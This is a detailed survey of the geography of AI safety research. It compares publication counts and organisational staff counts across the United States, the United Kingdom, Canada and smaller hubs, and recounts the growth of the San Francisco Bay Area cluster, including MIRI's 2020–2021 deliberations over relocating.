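# Where AI Safety Research Is Done: The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Smaller Hubs in Europe and Israel

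## How the field is counted, and what the counts show

AI safety research aims to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Most of the organisations that describe their work as AI safety research are in a few cities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, with smaller clusters in Zurich, Prague and Israel. Academic papers on AI safety come from a much wider range of places, and China produces more of them than any country except the United States. How concentrated the field looks depends on whether one counts organisations or papers, and on how broadly one defines "safety".

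AI safety has no settled definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares competing conceptions of the field and finds that most share much the same idea, that safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes theoretical work on possible harms, experiments to understand current systems, and experiments on making those systems less harmful. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reaches a similarly broad view by reviewing peer-reviewed papers and mapping which terms occur together in their titles and abstracts. The largest of the map's four clusters concerned trust, accountability and safety assurance, and another concerned the control of agents under constraints in uncertain environments. On this view, AI safety is a natural extension of the work engineers already do to make physical systems reliable.

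Staff at dedicated safety organisations often use "AI safety" more narrowly, to mean work on the most advanced systems, which might come to act against their developers' wishes or give dangerous abilities to people who misuse them.

### The kinds of work and who does it

Technical AI safety is the scientific and engineering part of the field, as distinct from policy, law and advocacy. The 2026 paper *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. It classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety research in a narrow sense, and put papers on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate classes. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

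Interpretability, working out what goes on inside a trained model, was the largest category with 657 papers. Another 457 dealt with training methods for alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. There were 298 on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs built to make it fail, and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, accounted for 164. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, and 55 papers were specifically about testing for dangerous abilities.

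Some kinds of work that matter to the smaller hubs hardly appear at these conferences. Agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what goal-directed agents are and how they could be made trustworthy, had 27 papers. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, had nine. Researchers in these areas often publish reports and blog posts instead. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, covers this material better because its compilers went through a year of preprints and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. They arranged some 800 links by research agenda. However, they spent only about two hours on each entry and did not try to identify where the work was done.

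Four kinds of institution do the research. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable models. Universities have both large centres and groups of three or four people around one professor. Nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Governments have joined more recently, most heavily in Britain, which set up its AI Security Institute in 2023.

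Many safety papers are joint work between institutions. In the conference data, Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers but led only 42. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, led 48, and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, led 46, though the criteria for leading a paper were looser for Mila than for the companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead divided each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. It credited academic institutions with 438 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, and companies with 255. Safety made up 14% of the academic institutions' research on generative AI and 20% of the companies', and the companies concentrated on alignment and testing.

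### Counting papers

The largest paper count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO deliberately defines the field broadly, as research focused on making AI systems work as intended, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. The count includes work on alignment, monitoring AI systems, explaining a model's decisions, removing unwanted bias, and keeping an image classifier accurate when the lighting changes. It excludes most privacy research and usually excludes research agendas, public policy papers, and articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem.

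The literature is too large to label by hand, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier to apply this definition. ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, describes the steps. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these and agreed with the original label 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly based on keywords or dates, and used them to label a further 15,000 articles. Finally, they trained a statistical model on those provisional labels to recognise safety papers.

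When the team checked the model against the human labels, 73% of the articles it selected were about safety, and it found 80% of all the safety articles. If these rates held for the whole corpus, the articles wrongly included would nearly offset the ones missed in the worldwide total. The same would be true for each country only if the errors were spread evenly across countries, which nobody has shown.

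The Emerging Technology Observatory's tables for 2019 to 2024 give the following figures for six countries. "Highly cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Country | All articles | Share | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
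| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 4% |

The shares of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada add up to 28% of all articles and 40% of the highly cited ones. Both sums are upper limits, because the Emerging Technology Observatory's Research Almanac counts an article once for every country where at least one author's institution is located, according to its *Documentation*. A paper from Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto would therefore enter the sum three times. The overlap is probably modest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that most safety papers by American researchers have no foreign co-author, and that their most frequent foreign partner since 2017 has been China rather than the United Kingdom.

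Missing data have the opposite effect. The American figures imply a worldwide total of about 56,300 articles, of which the ten leading countries account for at most 31,800. Japan is tenth with 931, so more than 26 other countries would each have to match it to fill the gap. A good part of the total must therefore be articles for which ETO could identify no country. Highly cited articles seem to have better records, since the ten leading countries account for about 74% of them. This affects the comparison between the three English-speaking countries' 28% share of all articles and their 40% share of highly cited ones. Measured against the ten leading countries alone, their share rises only from 50% to 54%, so their lead in influential work is real but smaller than the raw shares suggest.

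China's place in the table is secure and may be too low. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made it hard to obtain Chinese-language publications, and it warns readers to treat its figures on China with particular care. About 14% of China's articles are among the highly cited, almost the same as the American share, compared with 4% of India's. India's output grew almost sixteenfold in five years from a very small base. The average Indian article has 13 citations, compared with 48 for an American one, though papers that recent have had little time to be cited.

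The ranking also shifts with the topic. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted papers on bias in AI, one part of ETO's broad field, and found 389 with American authors, 79 with British, 60 each with Chinese and German, and 25 with Indian. The American count is more than six times the Chinese count in this study, compared with less than twice in ETO's table.

The American share of 21% isn't directly comparable with the Emerging Technology Observatory's older figures, because the method or the coverage must have changed. *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, gave 40%, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, gave 30%. In that second edition, 30% of roughly 45,000 articles is about 13,500 American articles. The current edition has only 11,829, about 1,700 fewer, in a larger total. The number should have risen, since the new edition dropped 2018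 and added 2024 in a field that was growing fast.

On 16 October 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) changed both its method and its data sources. According to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO built a new system for matching authors to institutions and countries, and the corrections lowered some publication counts. It also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, and with it about 7% of its publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, and an even loss doesn't change shares, so the corrected affiliations are the more likely cause of any change in them. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the new data, but it doesn't report the effect on AI safety separately.

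The drop in the American share from 40% to 30% also looks at least partly like an artefact. China stayed at 12% in both editions and Europe slipped from 19% to 18%, so neither gained the share that the United States lost. The current edition is a better guide to the trend because it uses one method for every year. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while each of the other nine leading countries at least doubled theirs. The American share has therefore been falling, but the published percentages do not show how fast.

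### Counting organisations

The other way to locate the field is to list the organisations that work on AI safety and add up their staff. Stephen McAleese did this in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on two websites where much of the field's discussion takes place, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. His unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), meaning one person's full-time work or the same amount shared among part-timers. He counted 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTEs, and a further 500 FTEs in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had put the technical figure at about 300. (The rows of his technical table add up to 629, including 25 at three bodies that closed in 2024. The total printed beneath them is 645.)

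He found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites, staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He called his final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess". The *Map of AI Safety v2*, one of the other directories of the field, sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories and lists discontinued ones separately, but it is a visual guide and doesn't count people.

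The table below roughly sorts the active entries in McAleese's list by country, which he did not do himself. It places each entry in the country of its main office, with a separate category for groups that work mostly online or have no obvious base.

| Place | Technical FTEs | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 355 | 59% | Anthropic 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29 |
| United Kingdom | about 143 | 24% | AI Security Institute 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo Research 19 |
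| Remote or hard to place | about 71 | 12% | Apart Research 30, Timaeus 8 |
| Canada | 10 | 1.7% | LawZero 10 |
| China | 10 | 1.7% | Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University 10 |
| Czech Republic | 10 | 1.7% | GoodAI 5, ACS 5 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 0.5% | Lakera 3 |
| Israel | 2 | 0.3% | CORAL 2 |

By this count, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have 84% of the technical workforce, and up to 96% if all the remote groups belong to them. The same three countries account for at most 28% of ETO's articles. Germany and India each rank around fourth or higher in at least one of ETO's columns, but neither has a clear entry in this count.

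Zurich, Prague and Israel together have 15 FTEs, or 2.5%. Two of the four entries in that count are in Prague: GoodAI, a company, and Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), a research group at Charles University. CORAL belongs in Israel because of its research lead, Vanessa Kosoy. According to her MATS profile, she is also director of AI research at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, and a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa. The profile also states that her work for CORAL, ALTER and the Technion is the same.

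Lakera is harder to place. The company sells protection for businesses that use AI, and Check Point, the Israeli security firm that agreed to buy it in 2025, describes it as "dual-headquartered in Zurich and San Francisco". It could equally be counted as American and, since the sale, arguably as Israeli. Its size is also uncertain. Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera* gives it 70 employees across the two cities, while McAleese lists three FTEs, presumably because he counted only research staff, which is reasonable. Counting all 70 employees under Zurich would raise the three small hubs' share of the total from 2.5% to 12%.

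The list counts David Krueger's group of 15 under Cambridge, but Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal. Moving his group to Canada's count would raise it from 10 FTEs to 25 and barely change the British figure. One decision about where to count a group can double or halve the figure for a place with few researchers, but it has little effect on the large American and British shares.

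### What the list misses

Readers raised objections within days of publication, and McAleese accepted many of them. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley argued that more people work on AI safety than the post counted, because it covered only AI safety organisations, and many academics do safety research full time without using the label or belonging to an organisation that does. The list could also undercount the academics it did include. It gave his own centre 10 FTEs, and he put the number at 18. McAleese agreed that he was using organisations as a proxy for the field, and said his count would miss, for example, someone who divides their time between testing language models on benchmarks and developing alignment methods.

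The same reader said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with AI safety in their name, and McAleese asked for suggestions. Yang's group at Peking University is the only Chinese entry on the technical list, although the policy list has several, among them the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Concordia AI. The contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include several people from Shanghai AI Lab, others from Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an official of India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, and staff of the Japanese and Korean government safety institutes. None of these bodies is on McAleese's technical list. The list therefore has gaps in Asia, but the contributors' names don't show how large the gaps are, because they don't indicate how many people work on safety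 in each country.

Readers also questioned the counts for frontier labs. On the LessWrong copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one was surprised at how few people it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list gave 30. McAleese replied that he had tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he might have set the numbers too low for companies growing so fast.

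A later estimate is much higher. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people out of more than 11,000 employees, with 119 of them at Anthropic. McAleese lists 85 for the first three companies and has no entry for xAI. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and people who work on protecting users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but declined to give their own figures.

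These errors skew the map in different directions. Counting more Chinese groups and academics would make the field look less concentrated, while counting more lab staff would make it look more concentrated, because the four companies have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the technical total to about 890 and cut the share of Zurich, Prague and Israel from 2.5% to 1.7%.

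The growth figures are less reliable than the 2025 count. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, but he gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed. Overstating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true total for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimate, or between 900 and 1,200.

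### Why the two counts disagree

The two sources differ partly because ETO's count covers a broader range of research than McAleese's list. ETO counts 93 articles from Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that makes car parts and has good reason to study whether a vision system fails in fog. Readers wouldn't expect to find Bosch on a list of AI safety organisations, and McAleese does not include it. Carnegie Mellon University ranks first among institutions in ETO's count, but McAleese lists only one professor's group there, Vincent Conitzer's.

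But a broad definition cannot fully explain the gap, because the gap remains when the definition is narrow. The 2026 conference count left out fairness and ordinary reliability, and its compilers then searched the full text of the safety papers for any link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports such a link for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the result. At least at these conferences, most of the growth in research on advanced AI systems now comes from people an organisation count would miss. The compilers did not sort the papers by country, so the number of those people working in China, Germany or India is unknown.

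The organisations share a common set of funders, programmes and employers, which the wider literature lacks. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears in ten. A count of organisations tracks this network of money and jobs, which is concentrated in a few cities much more than research on the subject is.

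A paper count misses much of what the network produces. ETO's corpus includes journal articles, conference papers and preprints, but not blog posts or unpublished company research. Its definition also tends to exclude the conceptual papers in which agent foundations researchers try to work out what the right questions are. This exclusion has little effect on the picture of the United States, but it matters more for Prague and Israel, where a few people doing this kind of work make up much of the local field.

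## The San Francisco Bay Area

The San Francisco Bay Area has more AI safety organisations than any other hub. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, lists fifteen active organisations clearly based in San Francisco, Berkeley or Stanford. They account for about 246 of the list's 604 technical full-time equivalents, or 41%, compared with 24% for the whole of the United Kingdom. Thirty-eight of the 246 work for a training programme and a shared office, where many staff support research rather than do it. Ten of the fifteen organisations were founded in 2021 or later, but the network they grew out of began with a small nonprofit that moved to California in 2005.

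### MIRI and the rationalist community

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. In the three years after its founding, Yudkowsky came to believe that such a system would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to give it them, and the institute made this its main research problem.

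The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A notice from the time, quoted in LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, lists better contact with donors and the chance to find staff and collaborators among the reasons. In December 2005 the technology investor Peter Thiel began a campaign that matched donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisers. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a public conference on AI and other future technologies, from 2006 to 2012, and held the first one at Stanford.

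Yudkowsky meanwhile wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, at first on a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started. In February 2009 he set up the website LessWrong, and its readers became the core of the rationalist community. Many of the visiting fellows who came to work at the institute for a few weeks had first heard of it through LessWrong, according to Timelines Wiki. In 2012 a group within the institute became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques at workshops.

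In June 2013 MIRI and CFAR took over one floor of a building in downtown Berkeley, two blocks from the University of California campus. MIRI (2013) expected the location to help it get to know professors and students, and noted that the university ranked first in the world in mathematical logic. Logicians were especially useful to MIRI because it was turning to agent foundations. One of its best-known results, from 2016, concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

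Other organisations with similar donors and readers also moved to the Bay Area. GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose staff later built up the foundation Open Philanthropy, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours moved from Britain in 2016 and 2017 and returned in 2019.

Some members of the community thought that too many people were moving to the Bay. LessWrong dates this argument to about 2016 and collects some of the complaints, including that newcomers expected a community and found a few well-connected people whose time everybody wanted. CFAR, however, reported in 2017 that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a workshop participant's "expected impact" had increased. This is weak evidence, since CFAR was judging its own alumni, and people willing to move for the cause were probably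 already more committed.

### A university centre and two companies

MIRI worked outside the universities. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start an academic centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led it. Three other Berkeley professors joined as investigators or collaborators, along with two from Cornell and two from the University of Michigan.

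Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives the reasons for the grant. A centre would make it easier for researchers curious about AI safety to learn about it and perhaps make it their career, and would let those already focused on it spend more time on it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help to establish safety as a normal part of machine learning. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of the budget he had in mind. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, within two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

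Much of CHAI's work concerns assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine tries to further a person's goals without knowing exactly what they are. It must infer them from what the person says and does, which gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction. The centre also looks for weaknesses in existing systems. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) counts 32 papers by student researchers in the year to April 2023 and singles out work showing that programs able to beat any human at the board game Go would lose to a simple strategy that no human player would fall for. Adam Gleave, one of the lead researchers on that project, finished his doctorate during the year and went to FAR.AI, a new safety nonprofit. Of the three other students who finished, one went to DeepMind, one to Carnegie Mellon University and one to a postdoctoral post at Berkeley.

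CHAI remains a meeting point for the field. It planned to host about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers at its tenth annual workshop in 2026, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Unlike MIRI and CHAI, it set out to build advanced AI itself, and it hired safety researchers to work alongside the people training its models. One of them, Dario Amodei, joined in 2016. He ran its safety team and a team studying scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training data. His sister Daniela joined in 2018 and became vice president of safety and policy.

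Amodei already had some contact with the older network. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, corresponded about whether MIRI's work was useful, and Timelines Wiki lists Amodei as a participant in their first phone call. In 2021 Tallinn led the first investment round in Amodei's company.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements with its leadership over how AI should be built, and they launched Anthropic about four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. All seven founders had worked at OpenAI. Before their time there, the physicist Jared Kaplan and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had shared a house with the Amodeis in San Francisco. Another founder, Tom Brown, was one of OpenAI's first 20 employees. He left for Google's AI laboratory and returned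 in 2018, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*.

Tallinn's round raised $124 million for Anthropic in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. When Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, it had about 40 people in a San Francisco office, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Four years later, investors valued the company at $965 billion. Researchers have continued to move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike, for example, co-led OpenAI's team on aligning systems more capable than people, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) lists him as Anthropic's head of alignment science.

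### The nonprofits and start-ups since 2021

Anthropic was one of several organisations that people from the Bay Area's existing institutions started within about three years. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on alignment theory. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, then built a team inside ARC that tested models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit, METR. Buck Shlegeris had worked at MIRI before he co-founded Redwood Research.

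People from UC Berkeley also founded safety organizations. Gleave set up FAR.AI, whose research includes robustness and deception. Dan Hendrycks, another Berkeley graduate student, co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco. In 2024 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and what happens inside them. Goodfire, a company founded the same year, also works on interpretability. One of its founders, Tom McGrath, came from Google DeepMind.

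The staff numbers below are the 2025 estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and they cover technical work only.

| Organisation | Founded | Where a founder worked or studied before | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | 40 |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | OpenAI | 4 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | MIRI | 10 |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | CHAI | 15 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | UC Berkeley | 5 |
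| METR | 2023 | Alignment Research Center | 31 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Google DeepMind | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | UC Berkeley, MIT | 15 |

Seven of the eight have at least one founder from an institution already in the Bay Area. These founders could start something new without moving away from their homes or colleagues, and this alone would make a hub grow once it had a few employers.

The figure of 15 researchers for FAR.AI is probably out of date. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the nonprofit gives the same starting figure but plans to have more than 30 researchers within a year and to add a division for technical work on governance.

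### Shared offices, training and events

Most of these nonprofits are small, and they share offices, recruits and meeting places. Constellation, a shared office that opened in Berkeley in 2021, hosts staff from several safety organisations, independent researchers and visitors from AI companies. It also runs fellowships. McAleese gives it 18 full-time equivalent staff, more than Redwood Research and ARC combined.

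Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, opened another Berkeley office in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. It closed the office after about a year and a half, according to its staff in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. Replacements appeared within months. On 29 September 2023, FAR.AI announced FAR Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety, on LessWrong. The next day Lightcone opened bookings for Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley that it had turned into a venue for conferences, workshops and longer stays. These venues let visitors from other cities meet much of the local field without joining a local organisation.

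MATS is the main way newcomers enter the field. It began in 2021 as a project of a Stanford group concerned with existential risk. People apply to work with particular mentors, most of whom are researchers at frontier labs, nonprofits or universities. Those accepted work full time on a research project for about three months, usually in Berkeley. They receive a stipend and meet regularly with their mentor, and MATS research managers help them plan the work and deal with problems. Recent cohorts have had around 100 people. Participants whose projects go well can continue for another six months or more.

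Many MATS graduates go to work for the organisations that supplied the mentors. Others have helped found new ones, including Apollo Research, which tests models in London, and Timaeus, which works on interpretability. MATS therefore also trains people for other hubs, but many of them first come to Berkeley, where they meet local employers.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a San Francisco office to hire more people and work with researchers there, according to its *Announcing our San Francisco office*. In *Reflections on AISI*, a departing staff member describes plans to return to the Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research.

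### MIRI's attempt to leave

In 2020 MIRI, the organisation that had been in the Bay Area hub longest, seriously considered leaving it. MIRI closed its Berkeley office in March because of the pandemic, and many of its researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside. MIRI (2020) reported surprisingly large benefits from living together somewhere quiet, and said that research decisions had become faster. Staff had already been discussing a move for several years because of the housing crisis, the local culture and the risk that conditions in the area would suddenly get worse. Moving the whole institute looked easier now that many of them had already left.

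MIRI was also rethinking its research. Since 2017 its main programme, most of it unpublished, had been a search for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the trial-and-adjustment method by which today's neural networks learn. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Other work continued, including infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how an agent can reason when none of its hypotheses about the world is exactly right.

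By November 2020 the leading candidates were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. A MIRI employee who posts as mingyuan, writing in a personal capacity, opposed both in *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020). The post estimates that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. Mingyuan had counted about 30 shared houses in Berkeley and eight in San Francisco, and assumed that each held five people and that half the community lived in such houses. This gives 380, which mingyuan considered low because the organisers of the community's 2019 winter gathering had sold nearly 300 tickets and open meetups drew about 150 people, not always the same ones.

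Mingyuan and some housemates then went through all the rationalists they knew and came up with five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

The post's main argument was that people working near each other can change jobs and start projects more easily. Mingyuan and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had each worked at four organisations in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Habryka had come to the Bay because MIRI and CFAR were there, and he thought it very unlikely that he would have relaunched LessWrong without knowing one of his collaborators socially. In a rural area with no other suitable employer, anyone who wanted to leave MIRI would also have to leave their home and most of their friends. Toronto had plenty of jobs, but many of the people concerned would need visas.

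Rob Bensinger (2021) explained in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that by the following May, MIRI's staff had spent hundreds of hours on the search and narrowed the list to about 30 parts of the United States. They wanted a campus of at least 20 acres, quiet and close to nature but within driving distance of a city. Such properties were rare, and they had found none for sale in decent condition around Madison, Wisconsin.

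The two favourites were Bellingham, Washington, and Peekskill, New York. Bellingham, a city of 90,000, lies between Seattle and Vancouver, and homes there cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, is a little over an hour by train from New York City. MIRI was still considering Austin, Texas; Reno, Nevada; and the parts of New Hampshire nearest Boston, but had not found a suitable campus in any of them. Bensinger thought MIRI was as likely to move to Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar as it was to largely give up on a campus and take offices in a city such as Reno.

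The most popular comment on Bensinger's post came from an Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, who worried that both favourites were so far from major cities that it would be hard to hire good people. Another reader added that people with working partners would be the most reluctant to come, because couples can most easily find two jobs in a large city. Several who had lived outside New York thought the journey from Peekskill would really take at least an hour and a half door to door. One person involved in the move had severe winter depression and saw a 40% chance of leaving within a year or two if MIRI went to the Seattle area.

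On 28 June 2021 Blake Borgeson, the MIRI board member who had led the search for a new location, announced that the institute would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to move came up. The main reason was that MIRI was unsure of its strategy and did not want to pay for an expensive move based on a guess about what sort of organisation it would be two or five years later. It also planned to put less emphasis on working from Berkeley and expected some staff to live elsewhere. Bellingham now seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

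### How far this is evidence of lock-in

Lock-in would mean that organisations stay in a place because the others are there, even if many of their staff would rather live elsewhere. The best evidence for it in this episode is mingyuan's own position. Mingyuan disliked living in the Bay more than most of the community did, and would probably have used magic to move everyone to Oxford if that were possible. *Location Discussion Takeaways* still recommends staying, because the community would break up if only some people moved.

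MIRI's stated reasons for staying support this explanation less well. An organisation that does not know what it will be doing in two years has good reason to put off an expensive move wherever it is based. The objections to Bellingham and Peekskill were mostly about distance from any large city, the weather and disease, and the Bay Area has no special advantage in any of these. The objections about recruitment and partners' jobs would have been much weaker against Boston or Toronto. Bensinger's criteria included easy visits from friends and collaborators, so MIRI may have cared about its neighbours more than the announcement suggests, but it did not give this as a main reason.

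The count of five also doesn't show that hardly anyone would leave, because Mingyuan and the housemates were guessing on behalf of people they had not asked, and only about a rural site. When Bensinger invited comments, the independent researcher John Wentworth gave an 80% chance that he would move quickly to Austin or the New York area if a hub began to form there, and over 50% for the other leading candidates if the community went too. He was only one self-selected commenter, but his answer suggests that the number of people who followed would have depended heavily on the destination and on who else was going. MIRI wanted a quiet campus, which had steered the search away from the places most likely to attract them.

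Organisations can leave the Bay Area, as 80,000 Hours did in 2019, though it moved to Britain, which already had a hub. MIRI's researchers also showed in 2020 that they could work well elsewhere for months. The case for staying depended more on hiring, changing jobs and founding new organisations, which a few months in the countryside could not test. That case was probably stronger by the time MIRI decided whether to move, because Anthropic, ARC and Redwood Research were all starting up nearby that year.

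MIRI moved away from technical research and now mainly tries to persuade the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In late 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff and a governance team, and it expected to spend about $7.1 million that year (MIRI, 2025). McAleese's technical list marks MIRI as closed in 2024, although the institute still supports a small amount of alignment research. Money no longer limits its growth. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with a $3.4 million fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. The institute is still based in Berkeley, but according to a recent hiring notice, new communications staff can work there, remotely or both.

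## American universities and Washington

Most of the published safety research in the United States comes from outside the Bay Area, chiefly from universities. The table lists the ten institutions with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and the ten with the most highly cited ones. It uses the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition of safety. A dash means an institution is outside the top ten on that measure.

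| Institution | Country | All articles | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | United States | 452 | 86 |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 87 |
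| Google | United States | 363 | 119 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 | – |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | – |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 86 |
| Nanyang Technological University | Singapore | – | 75 |
| University of Washington | United States | – | 73 |

The five American universities in the top ten for all articles account for at most 2,313 of the country's 11,829 articles, or about a fifth. Stanford and Berkeley together account for at most 7%. The six American companies with the most safety articles (Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia) account for at most 11%, and no other American company has more than 76 articles. Most of the remaining articles must therefore come from many other universities, none of which has more than 326.

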